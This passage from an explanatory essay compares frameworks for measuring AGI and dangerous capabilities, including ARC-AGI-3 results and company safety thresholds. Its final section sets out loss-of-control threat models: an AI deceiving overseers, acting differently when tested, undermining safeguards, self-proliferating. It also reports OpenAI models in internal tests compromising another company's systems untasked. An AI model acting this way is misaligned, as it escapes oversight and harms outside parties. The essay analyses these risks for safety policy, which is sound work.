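In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second framework, which has no total. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, thought that earlier attempts, among them the AGI score, failed to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech and actions
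- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic ones at once.

The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have never seen, and a third party checks the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

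A system above the human median on all ten faculties would be better balanced than most of the people it was compared with. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the real share must be higher, but still well under half. Burnell and colleagues are cautious even about a system that reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

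So far the profiles are hypothetical. The paper illustrates them with three invented systems and describes existing benchmarks as not good enough to assess real ones. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the half of the list where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

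Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that it is possible, "even likely", that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems. They note that these systems also have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser. They also acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They offer sensible predictions, for instance that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks. Until somebody tests such predictions, a low score for attention shows that a system differs from people but not what it will get wrong. For decisions about releasing a system, they want separate tests of the work it will do and of its propensities, such as its willingness to take risks.

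They also struggled to decide what exactly to test. They prefer to test the whole system, because modern systems come with search tools and other software that outsiders often cannot separate from the model. But if a system looks up a historical date, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They have no general solution and suggest considering each test individually.

### Whether the choice of domains is arbitrary

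Both ten-item lists draw on psychology and appeared within five months of each other, but they differ considerably. Speed accounts for a tenth of the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues think speed is important to measure, but leave it out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They list attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for any of the three. Hendrycks and colleagues say they have spread social ability across other domains: common sense covers some empathy, describing images requires recognising facial emotions, and reasoning includes theory of mind.

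How abilities are divided into domains can change the total considerably, even if the model's answers stay the same. Three of the ten domains in the AGI score concern memory, and GPT-5 did badly in all of them. Merging those three into one domain, scored at their average, would raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 65% if the resulting eight domains counted equally. Merging knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics instead, where GPT-5 did best, would lower it to about 47%.

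Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They say that a numerical score needs some set of weights, that theirs is one of many possible sets and others would also be reasonable, and that they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth. They also acknowledge that their examples are specific to English, that the knowledge tests are selective, and that they deliberately left out physical skills.

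The choice of domains is easier to defend. It is based on a long record of how human test scores group together, not just on the preferences of AI researchers. But that record describes how people differ from one another, and it gives no reason to count hearing as much as reasoning when assessing a machine.

Some conclusions hold whatever the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead. A system also needs full marks in every domain to reach 100%, provided that each domain has some weight. The scores in between, including 57%, depend on how the domains are weighted.

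### Chollet's definition: learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he avoids listing domains. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A high score at chess or calculus may only mean that developers trained the system heavily on that subject, so the score is a poor guide to how the system will handle something unfamiliar.

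His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. A person needs about 30 seconds for each puzzle, and about 300 seconds for the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025.

Each puzzle is unique, so that nobody can memorise the answers. Developers can get round this, deliberately or not, by training a model on millions of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, reports that when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the number codes for colours in ARC puzzles, although the instructions contained neither those numbers nor the name of the test. Gemini 3's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

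ARC-AGI-3 uses small, original games and keeps most of them private. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few kinds of action, but gets no instructions. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To win, the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level of a game it is

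*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number that the AI takes. There is a cap slightly above the human standard. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25% for the level, and if it takes 100 it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matched the baseline on the first three and then got stuck would score 40%, because the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

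Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, and no single person necessarily solved them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the middle result among the people who finished it, so those who gave up do not lower the standard. "Human level" therefore means something different here than in Levels of AGI, which uses skilled adults for comparison, or in the AGI score, where 100% represents a well-educated person who has mastered every domain.

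In March 2026 the best model on the official leaderboard scored half of one per cent. By November a model had full marks.

| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, no added tools | 0.5% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official, no added tools | 0.4% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Official, no added tools | 0.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard, model keeps chosen notes | 62.7% |
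| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapter, model keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapter, model keeps its reasoning | 100% |

Much of the argument about these results concerns memory. In July OpenAI announced that it had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed long conversations so that the model could keep using them. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

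ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results with and without an adapter of this kind. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each unfamiliar game and wrote them in a compact notation of its own, which it used to track the game and plan its moves.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The choice of harness accounts for 37 points, but Astra still scored 62.7% with the standard one, and in March no model had reached 1%. The harness that produced the higher score preserves the model's own work and gives it no instructions on how to play.

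A harness with built-in strategies, however, can help a model on some games and not on others. The foundation had earlier tested one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's designers had supplied a method that suited some games, and the model could not find one for the rest.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, along with users' complaints about the model's faults. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that the model got this score with a special set-up, and puts its score about 30 points lower without it. In the separate ARC Prize competition, the best entry scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 24% in 2025 to 91.25%.

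By the foundation's standard, an AI has learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do. But that standard counts only actions, not the reasoning between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the designers intended each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. A different measure of efficiency could lead to a different conclusion, so Chollet's approach also requires choosing what to count.

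The foundation does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. It describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and plans new ones as that gap narrows. The first scores above 99% came only about six months after the first scores below 1%, which left little time for anyone using the test as an early warning.

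## Lists worked back from catastrophic harms

AI companies mostly decide whether a model needs new safeguards the way Google does, by starting from a harm and listing only the abilities it requires.

Meta takes a similar approach but explains its steps in more detail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, quotes Meta's policy at length. Meta begins with outcomes, such as people with low or moderate skill obtaining known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact. It then describes what would have to happen first. A small group would have to learn enough science to succeed at complicated laboratory work, and would have to carry out the procedures consistently. Testers can turn these steps into tasks for a model, such as helping a beginner find out why an experiment failed.

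Working back from a harm gives people a useful way to argue about each entry on the list. Anyone who doubts an entry can ask which step of which path depends on that ability, and remove it if none does. The path also helps set the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. The AGI score measures every ability against a well-educated adult, but a model well below that level could be dangerous if it gave a beginner the one piece of help he lacked, and a model well above it could be harmless if the real obstacle was something other than knowledge. Because some steps do not involve the AI at all, tracing the path may also show that the cheapest precaution is outside the model, perhaps having suppliers check who is ordering a toxin.

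The published levels are less specific than the rule suggests. A model reaches Google's level for cyberattacks when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This restates the harm and leaves testers to work out which abilities would produce it. Google expects them to look at agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding, so they end up examining some of the general abilities that a harm-based list leaves out.

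### Five tests for an entry

OpenAI has published unusually explicit rules for what belongs on such a list. The current version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five tests:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible.
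- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

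Biological weapons pass the tests. Someone with basic technical training could get advice and help with laboratory work, then release a pathogen. OpenAI thinks millions of people could die if the ability to make new agents as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones spreads. Governments made biological weapons long before AI could help them, but the "net new" test also concerns who can make a weapon and at what cost, and OpenAI worries that a novice could now make one. An epidemic kills over months, so it is not instantaneous, but it passes the last test because nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release.

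Measuring these capabilities is harder, because no responsible tester will go as far as making a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI has automated tests covering the stages of an attack, and it can add expert reviews and laboratory studies. It concentrates on biology because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses those results as indicators for chemical weapons too.

Nuclear weapons easily meet the tests of severity and irremediability, yet in the same version OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of "research categories", which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five tests. The list also includes self-replication and sandbagging. OpenAI explains that basic information about weapon design is public, but building a working weapon requires extensive classified knowledge, specialised equipment and fissile material,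 the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. It adds that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

The need for fissile material is a reason to think that AI adds little to the danger, because even perfect advice from a model would not supply the uranium. Secrecy is a reason to think that OpenAI cannot find out how much AI adds. OpenAI does not publish a verdict on each test, so it is hard to know how much weight either reason carried. The difference would matter if a government already had the material and wanted help with the design. The physical obstacle would largely disappear, and the main reason for leaving nuclear weapons off the list would be that a private company could not test for them. That would be a good argument for asking a government laboratory to do the testing. OpenAI does plan to consult US national security officials about the risk,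 and it tests whether its models refuse high-risk requests about weapons.

Companies differ on which weapons to include. Google still groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones (CBRN), as did six of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had one of those six policies, but its current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons.

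### Three companies' thresholds

The table compares OpenAI's and Google's thresholds with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI and Google name their levels, and the table gives those names in italics.

| Area | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | *High*: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of catastrophic potential and use them | *Tracked*: helps actors with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of significant harm |
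| Biology, higher level | *Critical*: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without a person | Replaces the scarce experts that a team would need to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | *Critical*: helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks, lower level | *High*: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | None | None |
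| Cyberattacks, higher level | *Critical*: unaided, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None | *Critical*: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research, lower level | *High*: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | None | *Critical (acceleration)*: people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
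| AI research, higher level | *Critical*: does research at a superhuman level, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles | *Critical (automation)*: could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Most of the biology thresholds combine the attacker's skill with the novelty of the weapon. For example, Microsoft's policy, which METR also quotes, rates a model as medium risk if it gives an expert some help with a known weapon. The risk is high if the model gives real help to a moderately skilled person with a known weapon or to an expert with a new one. It is critical if the model makes a known weapon much easier for a person with little skill.

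Anthropic revised its higher biology threshold in May 2026. The 2025 version covered models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The current version covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. This follows the method more closely, because it identifies the obstacle that prevents the harm today and covers models that remove it.

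The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore show less uplift by Anthropic's standard than by the other two.

Companies that start from harm still arrive at different lists, and they disagree most about cyberattacks. OpenAI worries that automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that a skilled enough model could break through the company's own technical safeguards. In September 2026 it rated Astra its first Critical model in this category (*Path to Astra*). Google tracks the same risk but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model, so it doubts that the most expensive security would justify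 the harm to innovation. Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR had counted cyber operations among the threats covered by the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy.

A threshold's importance also depends on the response it triggers. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was particularly concerned about the cyber thresholds because only that category triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might act harmfully on its own. If OpenAI set the cyber threshold too high, a model could reach the High level in biology without triggering those safeguards.

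### What twelve companies and two governments list

METR found that the most common threat models in the twelve policies were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In its table, eleven of the companies cover biological weapons, ten cover cyberattacks (eleven if Cohere's mention of malware is counted), and only six cover automated AI research. Nine policies have capability thresholds of some kind.

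The twelve companies' agreement on the same three threats would be stronger evidence if they had worked separately, but they read one another's policies. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired its five tests and that Anthropic's policy influenced the reports it writes.

Which capabilities go on a list depends heavily on which harms it starts from. For example, the list from Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, includes child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. All of these harms already happen, and most would fail OpenAI's test of being net new. But insecure code could soon harm Cohere's customers, which is a good reason to test for it.

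The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

It also requires signatories to look for other risks. For each risk they identify, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may also use its propensities or estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached, so that reaching it can serve as a warning.

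California's SB 53, a law on transparency for frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk partly by size. The model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
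- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- it evades the control of its developer or user

The list can change depending on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. A poisoning that killed 100 people would be far below OpenAI's standard of thousands, but above the one in California's SB 53. Anthropic sets its own threshold higher still, at harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53 in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the two sets of rules. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, and notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore count as a catastrophic risk under the law without reaching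 any threshold in its developer's own policy.

The EU Code includes automated AI research in a list of abilities that could give rise to a risk, which is separate from its list of four risks. The definition in SB 53 does not include automated AI research.

### Why AI research is on the list

Under a strict reading of Google's rule, AI research is an odd capability to list. Writing better training software does not itself poison anyone or shut down a power station, and an attacker who wants to spread a disease does not need a model that can do AI research.

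The companies list automated AI research because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic is concerned about any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. It argues that automating AI research alone could speed up AI progress so much that the threats in the other fields would follow very quickly. OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks would appear faster than its staff could identify and control them. Google adds that someone who stole such a model and had enough computing power might soon build much more capable ones.

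The entry therefore belongs on the list mainly for reasons of timing. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and sets its alarm half a year of normal progress below the dangerous level. If progress doubles in speed, a model can cover that distance in three months and become dangerous between two tests. Tests for biological weapons might still be as good as ever, but they would come too late. Google allows for this by testing more often, or moving its alarms, when progress outruns its safety margin.

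To use such an entry, a company has to decide what counts as faster progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate, and the arithmetic is less obvious than it sounds. In its example, developers use 3 times as much computing power each year and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Together these have the effect of training with 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one:

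9 × 9 = 9² = 81

At the doubled rate, developers would achieve the usual yearly 9-fold increase in six months and an 81-fold increase in a year, because growth compounds. An 18-fold (2 × 9) increase in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, since log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

OpenAI's lagging indicator, a generation of progress in a fifth of the time, is far more demanding than Anthropic's threshold. With the same baseline of a 9-fold increase per year, a full year at that pace would bring an increase of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. OpenAI requires the pace to last only several months, but a company could still pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's Critical level.

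Anthropic has had to clarify its definition twice in 2026. According to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the February version could have meant that AI doubled either the overall rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant the rate of progress. The two can differ considerably, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish the same experiments.

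In July Anthropic addressed the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose that progress without AI assistance would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, perhaps because computing power had become scarce, and that AI tools brought it back up to 9-fold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since 9 is 3², but progress would be no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might continue at a steady rate, and the company wants to detect the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing. The new rate must therefore be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the increase.

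These conditions make sense, but one of them requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own AI, which nobody can observe. The company admits the threshold has been hard to apply.

Google's own rate of progress is useful evidence of whether a model can speed up AI research, because Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to use models for this. When it tests for help with biological weapons, it has to allow for attackers who might put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own staff did.

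### Harms that nobody foresaw or can test

A list of harms can include only harms that somebody has thought of. A parent who works out every way a child could reach the drain cleaner may never think about the small battery in the television remote. OpenAI promised in the first version of its framework to keep looking for "unknown-unknowns", and Google continues to look for other kinds of severe risk and to learn from incidents after a model's release. These practices are sensible, but an incident can reveal an overlooked harm only after the harm has begun, which may be too late to prevent most of the damage from an epidemic.

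The objection is not decisive, because nobody has a list that avoids the problem. A list based on human abilities covers more and so might catch something unexpected, but a company can't tell from a high score for memory or reasoning which harm to prepare for. Such a list would be more useful for showing when to search for new paths to harm. If a model suddenly became much better at many things at once, the people who traced the old paths ought to repeat the work.

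Requiring that a risk be measurable creates a different gap. A danger can be serious and still lack a good test, as the nuclear case shows, because testing depends partly on how much work testers have done and what they are allowed to know. OpenAI's best defence is that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. Safety staff cannot act on it, and managers under pressure to release a product can always say that the model has not reached it. The research categories are a reasonable compromise, provided that OpenAI does the research and is willing to move an entry back.

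Anthropic makes a similar choice less openly. Its threshold for automated research covers several fields that could affect international security, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Those tests could miss a model that transformed weapons development before it transformed AI research. Anthropic argues that AI's current strengths make AI research more likely to be transformed first, which is plausible because that work is done mostly on computers.

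An ability can also become harder to measure after it joins the list. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. The judgement had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Tests with clear results are most useful when a model is well below the threshold, although people usually want them most when it is close.

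### Arguments in place of fixed levels

Anthropic has responded to these problems by relying less on lists. Its first policy, in 2023, had fixed AI Safety Levels, each with its own required precautions. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. One reason it gave was that tests chosen in advance "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept the levels as labels for its present precautions, but it found a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models and instead described what a developer should have to argue.

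At the policy's lower biology threshold, for instance, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. The policy suggests precautions that will probably be necessary but leaves the argument to the developer.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such a case. Its section on the risk that Anthropic's models might act against human interests consists of eight numbered claims, each with a supporting argument. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. This makes the problem of unforeseen harms explicit, since a critic can challenge the claim directly by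 describing a path to harm that Anthropic missed.

An argument can also include evidence that has no score, such as experience with earlier models or the strength of a company's security. This helps with harms that are hard to measure. But an argument is easier to overstate than a test result. If the threshold is 80% on an exam and the model gets 85%, everyone can see that it has crossed the threshold. An argument with eight claims may contain one weak step that only a specialist would notice. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

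The thresholds also remain. A developer still needs a way to decide when it must present an argument to others, and Anthropic uses capability thresholds for that. So the change affects what happens once a model has a listed capability much more than which capabilities are listed.

### Who writes the thresholds

The companies that set these thresholds also build the models, test them, and lose money if a release is delayed. Each company's policy makes some allowance for what other developers do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but only if it admits this publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more cautious than the other developer. Google can argue that its own release adds little risk because similar models are already available. Anthropic no longer promises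 to follow its own industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not.

A serious argument for this flexibility is that if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one may lose its influence over how the technology develops. But every company can make this argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

OpenAI's response to Astra shows how much discretion the company keeps under its own framework, which requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it found that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cyber. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded to this and to a separate security incident by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended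 for release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It also tightened security and monitoring, and let some work on Astra continue under the new rules. These steps were substantial and costly, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were enough. It also announced that it would revise the framework.

Anthropic's record gives some evidence against the most cynical view. Both of its 2026 clarifications made the AI research threshold harder to reach, which on its own might suggest that the company was moving the threshold away from its own models. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic still judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

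The law still leaves companies largely free to choose their own thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the thresholds in it are the ones "used by the large frontier developer". Signatories to the EU Code also define their own tiers. These rules do make it harder for a company to ignore its thresholds quietly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes going further, with legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

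Outside review would help argued cases even more, since someone has to decide whether an argument is good enough. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually do this for all the leading developers. For now, its policy guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. OpenAI still sets the thresholds for its models, but in November 2026 it began admitting outside assessors, including METR. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

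## Lists of abilities that would let an AI escape human control

Most company thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks assume that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Some researchers instead list the abilities an AI would need to act successfully against the people who run it. This danger is usually called loss of control. In its framework for European rules, OpenAI attributes it to people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

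### Harm without a malicious user

The case for such a list starts with training, which shapes a model's behaviour but does not let developers specify its aims directly. Shevlane and colleagues point out that training methods are imperfect, so a model may learn an aim its developers did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has more money, computing power and influence, an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with the wrong aim would therefore have a reason to resist correction, even if it had no wish to harm people. Its overseers would try to stop it, so it could succeed only if it could overpower or mislead them.

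People who make this case also think these lists cover the worst outcomes. Shevlane and colleagues observe that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. When an attack succeeds, the survivors can usually still investigate, make arrests and rebuild, but people who could no longer correct their AI systems could not repair the mistake. The usual precautions against misuse, such as refusing dangerous requests and screening customers, would not help much because every user may be innocent. Other precautions could fail too. OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

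OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal security tests, the company's models went beyond their intended boundaries and compromised another company's systems, although nobody had told them to target it. This is good evidence that a model can cause this kind of harm without a malicious user. However, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, so the incident doesn't reliably indicate how a released model would behave.

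The argument is weaker as evidence of how likely an AI is to turn against its overseers. An AI can have a reason to resist correction without tending to resist it, and a model that answers one question and then stops may have no lasting aim.

### From superpowers to testable skills

Bostrom's book contains the first well-known list of this kind. He named six areas in which a sufficiently outstanding AI would have what he called a superpower:

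- intelligence amplification, or improving AI systems, including itself
- strategizing, or planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

Bostrom chose these six because each is a source of power, and an AI could use one to obtain others. A system that excelled at AI research might improve itself until it excelled at the other five. But he was describing an AI that had already far surpassed people. A model could become dangerous well before that, so his list is more useful for understanding the threat than for detecting it early.

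In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith named three properties an AI must have before it makes sense to worry that it will seek power. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve.

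Two of the narrow systems in the Levels of AGI grid show why he wanted all three. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a valuable scientific task, better than any person can, but it doesn't make plans. AlphaGo plans very well, but only within the game of Go, so it can't plan to take over its own power supply.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities, chosen so that developers could test for them in real models. The table shows how these correspond to the earlier lists and how each would help an AI that acted against its overseers.

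| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Bostrom, 2014 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Use against overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Hacking | Advanced capability | Computer security is one of the main barriers around an AI |
| Deception | Within social manipulation | Advanced capability | People correct only the faults they find |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Social manipulation | Advanced capability | People can grant access that the AI lacks |
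| Political strategy | Strategizing | Advanced capability | Institutions can overrule an individual overseer |
| Weapons acquisition | Technology research | Advanced capability | Weapons could deter or defeat people who resist |
| Long-horizon planning | Strategizing | Agentic planning | Overseers react, so a plan has to survive setbacks |
| AI development | Intelligence amplification | Advanced capability | The AI could become more capable, or build others that are |
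| Situational awareness | None | Strategic awareness, in part | The AI could behave differently when people are testing it |
| Self-proliferation | Economic productivity, in part | None | Shutting down one copy would not be enough |

Some of the definitions are stricter than their names suggest. Long-horizon planning has to work in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. That condition makes sense because overseers who noticed a failed first attempt would probably prevent a second. Deception requires the model to predict how a lie will affect a person and keep track of what it needs to withhold, not just produce a false statement.

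The biggest change in these lists between 2014 and 2023 is more emphasis on concealment. Bostrom's superpowers would mostly help an AI overpower its opponents, which only a very advanced system could do. Deception and situational awareness could matter much earlier, because a model far too weak to overpower anyone might still mislead the people who decide whether to release it.

Situational awareness is also narrower than Carlsmith's strategic awareness, because it covers only the model and its own circumstances, such as which company trained it. A system could know all this and understand little about politics, or the reverse. Newell and colleagues listed self-awareness because people have it. Self-knowledge belongs on a list about losing control because it could help a system escape control, even if the system has no inner experience.

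None of the nine abilities on the list is enough for a catastrophe by itself. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest situations to combine several, and they call for research on which combinations would be worst. Until that research exists, they suggest as a rule of thumb that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

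The rule is cautious, but it causes false alarms. Customers pay for models that can plan long projects, write secure software and improve AI systems. As models get better at useful work, more of them will have a worrying combination of abilities, and a list of abilities cannot show which of these models would act against their overseers.

### The entries in company policy

Three of the largest AI companies now have entries based on these lists, though the companies differ in how much weight they give to factors other than ability.

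| Entry | Ability | Access or use | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Can use details of its setting and get past basic oversight | Determines which uses need approval | Can be enough to clear a model |
| OpenAI: long-range autonomy | Can carry out a long series of actions that leads to severe harm, without human direction | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
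| OpenAI: sandbagging | Can perform differently in tests than in real conditions | Not in the definition | Part of the definition |
| OpenAI: undermining safeguards | Can weaken the safeguards placed on it | Not in the definition | Part of the definition |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge | Part of the definition | Can support the argument that a model is safe |

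Google's entry is a *tracked capability level*, which marks a risk of significant but not severe harm. A model reaches it when its reasoning about how to achieve goals gives it enough situational awareness and stealth (the ability to circumvent basic oversight) that, without further precautions, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Misalignment was only an exploratory category in Google's framework until April 2026.

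This definition leaves its key terms undefined: what counts as basic oversight, how much awareness is enough, and when the undermining of control becomes significant. The framework also includes no test or pass mark, and whether Google can rule something out depends on how thoroughly it has looked. Two competent teams could study the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the level, and outsiders would find it hard to show that either was wrong.

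The wording's one advantage is that doubt counts against the model, which is sensible for a danger that may be hard to detect. Google could keep that presumption and still publish the tests it relies on and the results that would change its conclusion.

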